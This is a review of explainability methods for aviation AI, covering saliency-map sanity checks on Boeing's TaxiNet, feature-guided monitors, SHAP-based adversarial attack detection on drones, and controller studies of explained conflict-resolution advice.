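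Boeing has also worked with EASA on an experimental taxiing system. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the system would receive a taxi clearance by radio, read it back, plan a route and steer the aircraft along it, using lidar to detect obstacles. The crew could override the system at any time.

TaxiNet is a much simpler Boeing prototype that only keeps the aircraft on the centreline. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes a camera on the right wing that feeds images to a network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline (the cross-track error) and its angle to it (the heading error). A handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. The network in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) has 24 layers, including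 five convolutional layers that scan the image for local patterns and three dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 neurons that combine the results. Researchers have studied several versions of TaxiNet, so a fault in one may not exist in another.

### How to make a saliency map

A gradient map shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel:

saliency of pixel i = ∂S / ∂xᵢ

S is the network's score, for example its confidence that the image contains a runway, and xᵢ is the pixel's brightness. The software runs the image through the network. It then works backwards from the score, one layer at a time, using the chain rule to calculate how much a small change in each pixel would change the score. A gradient of 0.5 means brightening the pixel by 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.005. One backward pass calculates the gradients for every pixel, and the software colours each pixel by the size of its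 gradient.

A gradient can be misleading because it describes only the effect of small changes. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (He, Aouf and Song, 2020) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore zero, although the output depends entirely on x. Similarly, a bright runway marking could be missing from a gradient map because the network's score is already at its maximum.

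A method called integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline, often a black image, to the real one. In the example, the gradient is 1 for half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the total change in x gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full change in the output.

An occlusion map requires no calculus. Cima and colleagues slide a rectangle of the image's average colour across the picture, run the network again at each position and record how far the score falls. Suppose that a landing network gives an image a runway score of 0.92, and an engineer covers six tiles in turn (the numbers are invented):

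| Covered tile | New score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Sky, upper left | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Sky, upper centre | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Hangar, upper right | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Grass, lower left | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Runway, lower centre | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Grass, lower right | 0.91 | 0.01 |

The map would be brightest over the hangar. For TaxiNet, the engineer would record the change in estimated distance instead. If covering a shadow moved the estimate from 0.5 to 2 metres, the estimate would depend heavily on that shadow.

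Each drop in the table is a real result from the network, which makes an occlusion map easier to trust than a gradient map. But the map can still miss features that the network uses. If either runway edge is enough for the network, covering only one changes nothing, and the map shows both as irrelevant. The rectangle also creates an image that no camera would take, so the score may fall because the image is unusual. SHAP has the same problem when it fills gaps with unrealistic flight data.

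### What a certifier could learn from a map

A certifier who saw the hangar map would have good reason to ask for more tests, such as approaches to runways with no hangar nearby, and might also ask how many of the training images contained a hangar. Cima and colleagues describe a well-known similar case, in which a classifier labelled a husky as a wolf and a saliency map showed that it was using the snow in the background.

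Cima and colleagues also report that a network trained to detect aircraft mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. The training images showed a type of helicopter whose rotor sits on a cone-like part. They suggest that visualising the network's activations could have helped explain why it kept making this mistake. A developer could then add images of cones to the training data, though the false detection revealed the fault, rather than a visualisation.

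Saliency maps are less helpful when the network detects nothing, because most methods explain a detection. Misses may be the more dangerous failure, since an undetected aircraft could lead to a collision. For these cases, Cima and colleagues aim to find out why the network overlooked the object, but say only that saliency maps and pictures of the network's activations can help. When there was nothing to detect, they suggest showing where in the image the network's confidence was highest, although it stayed below the threshold. This uses the network's ordinary output and requires no explanation method. For pilots, they mainly suggest something just as simple, a zoomed-in picture of the detected object that the pilot can check by eye.

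For certification, they propose assuming that the network uses its data in a way that does not suit real operations, then gathering enough evidence to reject that assumption. This rightly requires evidence that the network uses its data appropriately, but saliency maps can hardly provide it. One map centred on a hangar is enough to raise a problem, but even a hundred centred on the runway are only weak evidence, and they are no evidence at all if the method would have highlighted the runway anyway.

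### Randomising the network

In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this can happen. They reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. They took a trained image classifier and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output end and making new maps after each stage. In another test, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a fresh network to memorise them. That network got more than 95 per cent of its training images right but could only guess on new ones, so its maps should look different from those of a properly trained network.

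| Method | After randomising weights | After shuffling labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changed | Map changed |
| Grad-CAM (a coarse map from the last convolutional layer) | Map changed | Map changed |
| Integrated gradients, and gradient × input | Looked much the same, but positive and negative values were scrambled | Outline of the object still visible |
| Guided backpropagation (a gradient map that discards negative values on the way back) | No change | Still marked most of the object |
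| Guided Grad-CAM (the two methods multiplied together) | No change | Failed the tests overall |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that methods that fail these tests cannot help people debug a model. They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects in an image without using a trained model. The edge detector's output looked strikingly similar to the maps from guided backpropagation.

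This is a particular problem for runways, which have long straight edges and bright painted lines. An edge detector would outline the runway and its centreline, which is what an engineer hopes to see in a saliency map. Multiplying the gradient by the input is also risky. If a white marking has a brightness of 0.9 and the asphalt 0.1, and both have random gradients of the same size, the marking will appear nine times as important. From such a map of an untrained network, an engineer could conclude that the network had learned to follow the centreline.

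*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of sanity checks depend on the images and the task. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object because there is nothing else to highlight. The study used pictures containing two objects and trained networks to identify one or the other. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed this version because their maps highlighted the object that determined the label. A landing image usually contains one runway, so an engineer could adapt the idea by adding a taxiway or a straight road and checking whether the map also highlights it.

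The original tests have nevertheless remained in use. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended them to object detectors, the type of network that finds the runway in a landing system. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, presents the tests as a remedy for the weaknesses of other measures, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used gradual randomisation to check the maps from a newer kind of vision network. However, passing the tests shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, and the map may still describe their effect wrongly.

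Cima and colleagues included the tests in four conditions they suggest for saliency maps in aviation. A map should change when the model is untrained and when the data are randomised, and the method should not use the correct answers. The last condition is that maps have "adequate properties", for example being brightest around the object and darkest elsewhere. That condition could do harm, because an accurate map of the network that depended on the hangar would fail it, while an edge detector might pass. It would make more sense to judge the method on networks with a deliberately planted fault, such as dependence on a hangar, and to count a map that highlights the hangar as a success.

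### Reading rules from TaxiNet's neurons

*Case Study*, by Kadron, Gopinath and other NASA and Boeing researchers, describes another difficulty with saliency methods. When they applied a version of Grad-CAM to TaxiNet's estimate of the distance from the centreline, it highlighted most of the image. They argue that these methods suit classifiers, in which a higher output means more confidence in a label, whereas a larger distance estimate does not mean more confidence.

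They therefore asked instead whether the estimate was within 1 metre of the true distance. For 13,885 images, they recorded which neurons in the dense layers were on, and fitted decision trees to find patterns associated with accurate or inaccurate estimates. One rule was that if five particular neurons in the first dense layer are off, the estimate is within 1 metre of the true distance. It held for 1,792 images. When they applied the saliency method to those five neurons instead of the output, the map highlighted the area between the aircraft's nose and the centreline, as their experts had expected.

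The explanations were more informative when the network was wrong. In one sequence of images, the map highlighted a blue line on the ground, which the researchers think probably interfered with the estimate. In another, it highlighted nothing, which they took to mean that the network had no clear feature to use. Both interpretations are plausible, but confirming that the blue line interfered would require a further test, such as removing it from the images and running the network again.

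On 2,777 new images, the rules for correct behaviour had very good precision, and those for incorrect behaviour were right more than 70 per cent of the time. The researchers could not prove the rules for the full network because available solvers could not handle its layers. They obtained proofs only for a small network that takes images of 16 by 8 pixels. For 33 of 111 image sequences, they proved that this network's distance estimate stays within 10 metres throughout a region containing the sequence. These proofs limit the estimate, not the aircraft's position, so a network that always output zero would also pass.

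Another approach links neurons to concepts that people use, such as a shadow or a skid mark. In feature-guided analysis, people first label a few hundred images by hand. A decision tree then finds ranges of neuron values that occur only when the concept is present. Two figures describe how well a rule works on new images:

precision = (images that match the rule and show the concept) / (all images that match the rule)

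recall = (images that match the rule and show the concept) / (all images that show the concept)

Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, list the original TaxiNet results, which came from 450 labelled images. These are some of the twelve rules:

| Concept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Centreline present | 93.0% | 100% |
| Centreline absent | 100% | 12.0% |
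| Shadow present | 100% | 69.2% |
| Dark skid marks | 94.4% | 43.5% |
| No skid marks | 0% | 0% |
| Aircraft on the centreline | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| Average of all twelve | 76.65% | 61.88% |

On new images, the rule for an aircraft on the centreline was wrong for more than six out of seven of the images it matched, and the rule for no skid marks was wrong for every image it matched. Checking only the images used to find the rules would not have revealed these failures, because every rule was perfect on those.

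The method's inventors suggested using the centreline rules to enforce an operating limit, since TaxiNet cannot be expected to work without a centreline. A monitor that rejects images matching the "absent" rule would catch only 12 per cent of those without a centreline. One that accepts only images matching the "present" rule would keep every image with a centreline, and about 7 per cent of the images it accepted would have none. The second design is much safer, but these figures come from a validation set of only about 225 images.

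*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) tried a similar monitor, using rules for wrong answers of the kind Kadron and colleagues had found. The researchers extracted the rules from 5,554 test images and used only those that matched more than a set number of the images, to cover many inputs while keeping precision high. An aircraft with this monitor would need a safe way to continue or stop if the monitor rejected several images in a row.

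Other researchers cannot check the TaxiNet rules because Boeing's images are not public. Formica and colleagues rewrote the method and tried it on handwritten digits and images of lymphoma. Precision was above 99 per cent, but average recall was only 60 per cent on the digits and 46 per cent on the lymphoma images. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) then combined several rules for each concept, which raised recall by about 26 per cent on the digits and 31 per cent on the lymphoma images and lowered precision by less than 1 per cent. The gain might carry over to TaxiNet, but digits and tissue samples are easier to label consistently than a faint shadow on a runway.

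*VeriX* (2022) offers explanations with a mathematical guarantee. It looks for a group of pixels that, if left unchanged, keep the output nearly steady even when all the other pixels change by up to a fixed amount. The researchers trained a simpler network on taxiing images and found that it relied mainly on the centreline. They allowed changes of up to 5 per cent, enough for a modest change in brightness. A hard shadow can darken asphalt far more than that, so the guarantee would not cover it.

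### The shadow on the runway

Fremont and colleagues found, without using a saliency map, that shadows were a serious problem for the version of TaxiNet they tested. Boeing gave the academic researchers on the team the network without telling them which images it had been trained on. They ran more than 4,000 simulated taxi runs of 30 seconds each, varying the aircraft's starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres of it, then had to stay there. It succeeded in only 55 per cent of runs and left the runway in 9 per cent.

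The researchers then plotted performance against each condition. The network did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim, and around 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, which was surprising because the images were bright and sharp. The researchers compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the frame shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon.

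The researchers tested this guess by repeating the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the erratic afternoon performance disappeared. When they replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading, the aircraft succeeded in all the cases it had previously failed, which showed that the fault lay in the network and not in the steering controller.

The simulation showed how often the aircraft left the centreline because of the shadow, and that removing the shadow would solve the problem. A saliency map might have highlighted the shadow sooner, if someone had made one for a clear afternoon, but it would not have shown either of these things. The team used the simulation results to change the training data. Retraining on a wider range of conditions raised the success rate to 82 per cent and made performance consistent throughout the day. Another version, trained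 on extra images from around the intersection and the start of the runway, reached 86 per cent and left the runway in 0.5 per cent of runs.

Knowing the cause did not always lead to a good fix. When the researchers further trained the network with the 82 per cent success rate on intersection images, its success rate fell to 73 per cent. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14 per cent failure rate is clearly too high for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was never meant for service.

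Labelling images for the feature-guided analysis also exposed gaps in the data. The people who labelled the 450 images found only daytime scenes, cloudy weather and good visibility, so Boeing's experts learned what kinds of images to add. The labellers found these gaps by looking at the images, before any rules were extracted from the network. Errors were also larger in images with shadows or dark skid marks. Fremont and colleagues confirmed the effect of shadows in their version, but adding a tyre mark in the simulator made almost no difference. The two versions may have had different faults, or the images with dark skid marks may have had something else in common, which a comparison between groups of images cannot rule out.

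By comparison, the maps that showed TaxiNet following the centreline mainly reassured people. They matched what experts expected, and nobody had to change anything. Kadron and colleagues intended their findings to help developers debug the network, and the blue line could have led to a change, but it remained a likely, unconfirmed explanation.

### Attributions as an alarm on drones

Researchers have also applied SHAP to small drones that steer by depth camera, which records the distance to whatever is in view. He and colleagues trained a quadrotor to fly around obstacles towards a goal, which it reached in about 75 per cent of simulated attempts. They used a fast approximation of SHAP to produce a map and a short verbal explanation for each steering command, so that non-experts could see why the drone turned right rather than left. They judged the explanations useful and reasonable, but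 this is a weak test of whether the explanations reflect how the model made its decisions. The failed attempts could be used to test whether the explanations reveal the cause of a crash.

Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used attributions to detect attacks without a person having to read them. They trained a similar drone in simulation, then attacked it with changes to the depth image that were too small for a person to notice but chosen to push the drone off course. The share of obstacle courses it completed fell from 97 to 35 per cent. The researchers suspected that the attack would also disturb the pattern of SHAP values, so they trained other networks to recognise the disturbance.

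One detector analysed the SHAP values of the depth image as a picture and was right 80 per cent of the time. The other tracked the SHAP values of a layer inside the drone's network over ten time steps. It was right 91 per cent of the time and fast enough to run during flight. For this to work, the attributions only had to look different under attack, which Hickling and colleagues could measure, even if they did not faithfully explain the drone's decisions.

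A detector with 91 per cent accuracy would still raise mostly false alarms in service, because attacks are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 decisions were under attack, and the detector were right 91 per cent of the time both with and without an attack, it would catch 91 attacks but raise 8,991 false alarms. About 99 in every 100 alarms would be false. An attacker who knew about the detector might also try to keep the SHAP values looking normal. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers deliberately manipulated saliency maps.

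Landing systems can use geometry rather than saliency maps to detect errors. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that locates points on the runway and estimates its uncertainty about each one. The software then checks whether redundant measurements agree, using a method adapted from satellite navigation. If three corners of the runway imply one aircraft position and the fourth does not fit, the system can reject the result. This check does not require an explanation of why the network misplaced the corner, and engineers can measure how often it misses an error or rejects a good result.

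Those measurements apply only to the conditions in the test images. *LARD 2.0* (2026) reports that studies of vision-based landing typically rely on private data or a single simulator and rarely describe their operational design domain in detail. Without that detail, a certifier cannot tell whether the tests or the saliency maps covered a clear afternoon with the aircraft's shadow across the runway.

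## Explained conflict advice for air traffic controllers

Unlike engineers, who can study a saliency map for as long as they like, air traffic controllers would have to read explanations while the aircraft keep moving. Their main task is to keep aircraft apart, and the usual minimum for high-altitude traffic is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. If two aircraft are on course to break both limits, they are in conflict, and a controller must change the heading, speed or level of at least one of them.

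Researchers have built software that proposes such changes, but no system in operation automates these decisions, according to Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*. Tools now in use flag conflicts and predict flight paths without suggesting what to do. The evidence on explained advice therefore comes from prototypes in simulators.

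### One conflict, several good answers

Suppose that aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B north at the same level, both at 480 knots, or 8 miles a minute. A is 40 miles from the point where their paths cross, and B is 44 miles from it. If r is B's position relative to A, and v is B's velocity relative to A, the aircraft are closest after

t = −(r · v) / (v · v)

and the distance between them is then |r + vt|. With r = (40, −44) and v = (−8, 8), they are closest after 5.25 minutes, at 2.8 miles. A turn by B changes that distance (assuming that it turns at once):

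| Instruction to B | Closest distance |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 miles |
| Turn left 5 degrees | 5.4 miles |
| Turn left 10 degrees | 8.0 miles |
| Turn left 15 degrees | 10.6 miles |
| Turn right 5 degrees | 0.2 miles |

All three left turns are legal. The smallest adds the least distance to B's route but leaves little margin if the wind changes. The controller could also slow B down or climb one of the aircraft, and experienced controllers prefer different options.

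If the software recommends a left turn of 10 degrees and explains why, the controller may like the explanation, understand the system better, accept the advice, or make a better decision. Each of these outcomes can occur without the others, though studies often treat them as one. For example, a controller might like a clear explanation for a turn to the right and accept the advice, even though the turn has disastrous results.

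### MAHALO: advice in the controller's own style

An earlier project, MUFASA, showed sixteen controllers disguised replays of their own past solutions and presented them as advice from software. The controllers accepted this advice more often, and responded to it faster, than advice in a different style. But they rejected their own solutions 25 per cent of the time, according to *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*.

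The European project MAHALO studied transparency and conformance, which is how closely the advice matches the controller's own style. In this project, transparency means how much information about the advice the display gives the controller, not how readable the model is. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* classifies software by both properties in a table and labels software that is high in both "Perfect AI". The table describes all advice that matches the controller's style as "the right thing", which is correct only if the controller's own solution would have been right.

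Westin, Borst and colleagues describe the main experiment in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Thirty-four controllers took part, and the researchers analysed results from 32 of them (18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden). The experiment used SectorX, a medium-fidelity simulator with displays based on those of the Maastricht control centre. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that managed routine traffic and advised a new heading for one aircraft in each conflict.

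The advice came in three kinds. Personal advice imitated the individual controller. With only six examples of each conflict, the researchers had too little data to train a stable network for each person, so they built this advice from patterns in the recorded solutions. Group advice came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions. Optimised advice came from reinforcement learning software that kept aircraft apart with short detours, regardless of controllers' habits.

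The simplest display drew a line for the advised heading. A fuller one added a diagram of the speeds and headings that would cause a conflict, and the fullest also explained the solution in text, including the target separation distance. Each controller saw all nine combinations of advice and display in two different conflicts. The displays described the geometry of the conflict and the goal of the advice but not how the neural network worked, so the experiment did not test whether controllers benefit from explanations of a network's reasoning.

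Westin and colleagues recorded whether controllers accepted, altered or (in Sweden only) rejected the advice, how quickly they responded, and how much their achieved separation differed from the advised separation. Controllers also rated their agreement, understanding and workload, and how closely the advice resembled their own solution. Trust was part of the project's research question but was not one of the experiment's seven measures.

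The effects of conformance on agreement varied from one conflict to the next:

| Conflict | Agreement ratings |
|---|---|
| Italy, first | Optimised advice above personal and group |
| Italy, second | Depended on both the advice and the display |
| Sweden, first | Personal and optimised above group |
| Sweden, second | Personal and group above optimised |

The oddest result is the first Italian one, in which controllers changed the separation distance by about 0.5 miles after optimised advice and by 1.6 miles after personal advice. They also tended to rate the optimised advice as more like their own solutions. The personal advice apparently did not match their style. Most controllers had varied their solutions in the first session, which made their style hard to imitate from six examples.

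The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it came 20 seconds into the run and aimed for 6.6 to 7.7 miles of separation, while in Sweden it came after more than a minute and a half and aimed for about 10.5 miles. The results for optimised advice may therefore reflect its timing and separation margin. Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable, but this conclusion fits the Swedish results much better than the Italian ones.

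Transparency had no significant main effect on any measure. In the second Italian conflict, more information raised agreement with group advice and lowered it for personal and optimised advice. The researchers had expected fuller displays to make controllers more positive, but the responses were, if anything, less positive.

The researchers suggest that stating the intended separation made disagreements easier to see. A controller who would have turned B left by 5 degrees might accept a line on the screen, then object on reading that the intended separation is 10.6 miles. To explore this, the researchers split the controllers into halves by how close their usual separation was to the optimised advice. With the fullest display in the second Italian conflict, the closer half typically did not change the advised distance, while the other half changed it by a median of 2.6 miles.

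If that interpretation is right, the explanation was useful because it made some controllers less willing to accept the advice. The evidence is thin, though, partly because the groups had only seven or nine people each. Westin and colleagues also report eleven significant comparisons, but seven measures, four conflicts and three displays allow 84, and about four of those would look significant by chance.

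*Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reports that controllers were open to using the system but less keen to accept every solution without inspecting it first. This caution is sensible with an unproven system, though a project that wanted high acceptance might see it as an obstacle.

### ARTIMATION: three ways to present a solution

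ARTIMATION, another European project, compared a bare recommendation with two visual explanations. Hurter, Degas and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a search method rather than a trained network, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*. It starts with many sets of flight paths and scores each set on conflict duration, path length and number of turns. It keeps mostly the best sets, alters and combines them, and repeats.

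For A and B, the "black box" display would draw B's new path, mark where to turn and show a closest distance of 8.0 miles. The heat map would add the other paths the algorithm had tried, with safe areas in green and those that led to a conflict in red. The storyboard would show the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and a version for a controller who waited until the last safe moment to act.

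This heat map comes directly from the search, unlike the maps of average actions that researchers have used to study drone policies, so there is good reason to consider it faithful. It is still not easy to read. A's straight path would be both green and red, because it is safe only if B turns. An area may also have no colour because the algorithm hardly explored it.

Eleven experts and ten students took part at a French aviation school, ENAC in Toulouse. The experts were mostly instructors, and the students were about to start work at control centres. For each conflict, they watched a 45-second video of the traffic, studied one of the displays for 30 to 60 seconds, drew the solution they wanted, and answered questions. These are some of the average scores, where 5 means strong agreement:

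| Statement | Black box | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why it was generated (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why it was generated (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
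| I would want to keep using it | 3.22 | 2.23 | 2.78 |
| I like the new interface | 3.78 | 2.67 | 2.22 |

Nearly all the averages are multiples of one ninth, so they may cover only nine or eighteen of the 21 participants. People felt they understood the reasons for a solution about equally well with or without the explanations, so the averages don't suggest that the explanations achieved their main purpose. The statistical tests combined the two questions about understanding, and the black box scored significantly higher than the storyboard.

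Experts also found the black box significantly more acceptable than either explanation, and in interviews all eleven preferred it. Six of the ten students also preferred it, while three chose the heat map and one the storyboard. Students who liked the heat map said it was visually appealing and let them work out their own solution. Students trusted the advice more than experts did, whichever display they saw, and the choice of display made no significant difference to trust. Experts tended to compare the advice with their own solution and assume theirs was better. Students treated the two as equals, and more often said that a mismatch made them doubt themselves. That doubt would help when the student was wrong and the software right, but could be dangerous the other way round.

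In a later analysis, *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) compared only the black box and the heat map, apparently for the same 21 people. They used scalp electrodes to estimate mental workload from the ratio of two kinds of brain wave, and found it slightly lower with the heat map. They also report that the heat map made people more willing to use the system. This contradicts Hurter and colleagues, who combined the same two questions, about future use and about liking the interface, and found the black box significantly more acceptable. The newer paper does not explain the difference, so its finding on willingness is weak support for explanations. The workload result does not conflict with the earlier paper, but lower workload is an advantage only if decisions remain at least as good.

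*Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) reviews several related experiments. In another part of ARTIMATION, controllers saw bar charts that explained predicted take-off delays, made with SHAP and two other attribution tools. They preferred one of the other two, but complained that none of the three showed why the selected factors mattered operationally. In a study of unusual runway exits by Pushparaj and colleagues, explanations affected controllers' trust and brain activity, but there was no evidence that controllers found the explanations understandable, and they preferred to have no explanations. A third project, TAPAS, tested prototypes with controllers, mainly against a usability checklist.

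### Time pressure

Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving explanations out of time-critical tasks and using them in training, planning and reviews after an event. Experts had told the researchers that they decided faster with the black box, and that studying a fuller display could distract them from other traffic. This reasoning is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because participants had up to a minute with a still display and no other aircraft to manage.

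MAHALO found no significant effect of transparency on response time, but its samples were small, so the fuller displays may still have slowed controllers slightly. The controllers also handled only one conflict at a time while software managed the rest of the sector. A harder test would add a second conflict while the controller was reading about the first, and measure how long the controller took to notice it.

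Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) turned the results of both projects into design advice in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* and presented it to EASA experts as a contribution to operational explainability. They recommend transparency for tasks without time pressure and when the controller and the system disagree. They also recommend that the system give its advice before the controller has decided what to do. Explaining disagreements is hard to combine with advising this early, because the system would have to predict the disagreement, and MAHALO's personal models were not reliable enough for that.

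Neither experiment supports another guideline, which states that more transparency improves understanding of the system. MAHALO found no main effect of transparency on understanding, and ARTIMATION's participants understood the black box at least as well as the explanations.

### When controllers want an explanation

Fennedy and colleagues asked whether controllers want explanations at all. They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries for two to three and a half hours each. The controllers imagined that software had advised turning one aircraft and changing the level of another, then considered eleven reasons for wanting an explanation. Because the advice was hypothetical, the study covers what controllers expect to need rather than how they behave.

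All eight controllers wanted explanations for writing reports, and seven wanted them for talking to supervisors. Six wanted to know why the system had treated two similar conflicts differently. Yet they ranked reports and communication as the least important of the eleven goals and safety as the most important, although the differences were not statistically significant. Two controllers also hoped that AI could write a report in a way that protected them, but an accident investigator would have good reason to distrust an explanation written for that purpose.

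Seven of the eight saw no need for an explanation when the advice matched their own view. Skipping it saves time, but if the controller and the software have made the same mistake, an explanation may be the last chance to notice it. For example, both might rely on an outdated wind forecast and agree that 5 degrees is enough for B.

Half the controllers wanted an explanation when they disagreed with the system, and one said that it could completely change a decision. Five thought an explanation would not help if they already doubted the system, and one pointed out that they would be sceptical of the explanation too. Several suggested a "Why?" button or a way to switch explanations off, much like the explanations on request in EASA's EXP-16.

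### Watching software control the traffic

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, has tested software that controls a whole simulated sector. One program, Hawk, follows rules drawn from interviews with experts. Another, Falcon, searches for efficient plans for all the aircraft together, and neither program is a trained neural network.

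*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, November 2026) reports preliminary findings from sessions in which controllers thought aloud while watching both programs. The displays marked the aircraft that each program treated as relevant to its decision and listed its recent instructions, and Falcon's display also drew its plans. The researchers do not say how many controllers took part, and they had no comparison group without these displays.

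The controllers used the displays to find specific faults. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one behind it might catch up. The controllers judged Hawk too cautious, because the speed difference was only 12 knots and the gap would shrink by a mile every five minutes. In another case, they could not understand why Hawk kept steering an aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation. They found Falcon's plans useful but said there was a lot to interpret.

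Trust fell when a program repeated a mistake. One controller described an "increasing amount of negativity" after the program again failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. This is how calibrated trust should develop. Procter and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people decide whether to trust a program but does not guarantee that they will. However, the controllers could also see the poor instructions themselves, so without a comparison group it is unclear how much the displays added.

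Carvell and colleagues tested the competence of the same two programs but did not study explanations. In their test, instructors watch a program handle three 30-minute exercises from the course for new controllers, then grade its safety, controlling, planning and coordination. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes another rule-based program, with a display that lets instructors replay each conflict, the strategy chosen and the resulting changes. The display is designed for reviewing decisions after an exercise, and the paper's description of it is not evidence that it helps controllers make better decisions.

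### A learned agent without controllers

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, a 2025 book chapter posted online in July 2026, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque used reinforcement learning to train a network to guide one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. At each step, the network estimates the future reward for turning left by 5 degrees, going straight or turning right by 5 degrees, and the aircraft takes the option with the highest estimate. The simulation included no other traffic, and no controllers took part in the study.

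Mehmeti and colleagues calculated the gradient of the highest estimate with respect to each of six inputs and plotted the results as bar charts. The no-fly zone's coordinates had the longest bars as the aircraft passed it, and the target's bars grew longer afterwards. They interpret this as a shift of attention from safety to reaching the goal.

The charts do not support that interpretation. The centre of the no-fly zone stayed at the same coordinates throughout training, so the gradients for those coordinates describe the network's response to a change it was never trained on. SHAP would have attributed zero importance to those inputs, as it did to the constant sideslip request in the Delft study.

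The gradients also explain the estimated reward rather than the choice of turn. If moving the aircraft a mile raised all three estimates equally, the bar would be long but the decision would stay the same. The researchers could have explained a left turn by taking the gradient of the difference between the left and right estimates.

Hamm (2026), in *Explainable RL agents for conflict resolution in air traffic control*, applies SHAP, saliency maps and action heat maps to reinforcement learning agents that resolve conflicts between aircraft. This is closer to a controller's task, but researchers would still need to check whether the explanations accurately reflect how the agents decide, and then whether they help controllers.

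### Liking, understanding, accepting and deciding

The studies differ in what they measured, and none scored the quality of controllers' decisions with and without an explanation:

| Study | People | Liking | Understanding | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAHALO (Westin and colleagues) | 32 controllers | Not measured separately | Own rating | Recorded response to advice |
| ARTIMATION (Hurter and colleagues) | 11 experts, 10 students | Ratings and interviews | Own rating | Agreed or not |
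| Fennedy and colleagues | 8 controllers, interviewed | Stated preferences | Not tested | Imagined advice |
| Procter and colleagues | Controllers, number not stated | Comments | Comments on specific faults | Not measured |
| Mehmeti and colleagues | None | None | None | None |

Ratings of understanding are weak evidence, because people can wrongly believe they understand a system. A better test would show controllers a new conflict and ask them to predict the advice. The controllers who worked out why Hawk was too cautious came closest to doing this, but nobody scored their answers.

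Every participant in ARTIMATION drew a solution, so the researchers could have measured decisions by scoring the drawings for separation, extra distance and number of instructions. Instead, Hurter and colleagues report "task performance" from questions about whether the tool would make people faster or more accurate. MAHALO measured how far controllers departed from the advised separation, but a departure could make a solution better or worse.

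A test of calibrated trust also needs advice that is wrong. Neither MAHALO nor ARTIMATION deliberately included unsafe advice, such as turning B to the right. Bluebird's controllers saw poor decisions, but only as observers, with no choice to accept or reject them. With good and bad advice in the same experiment, researchers could calculate

discrimination = (share of good advice accepted) − (share of bad advice accepted)

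Suppose that 90 out of 100 recommendations are good (the acceptance rates are invented):

| Display | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Discrimination | All advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 76% |
| Attractive explanation | 95% | 70% | 25 points | 92.5% |
| Predicted closest distance | 80% | 10% | 70 points | 73% |

Researchers who measured only acceptance would choose the attractive explanation, even though it leads controllers to accept the most bad advice. The plain distance is the best of the three explanations, despite having the lowest acceptance. Over-reliance experiments outside aviation therefore include planted errors to test whether people accept bad advice.

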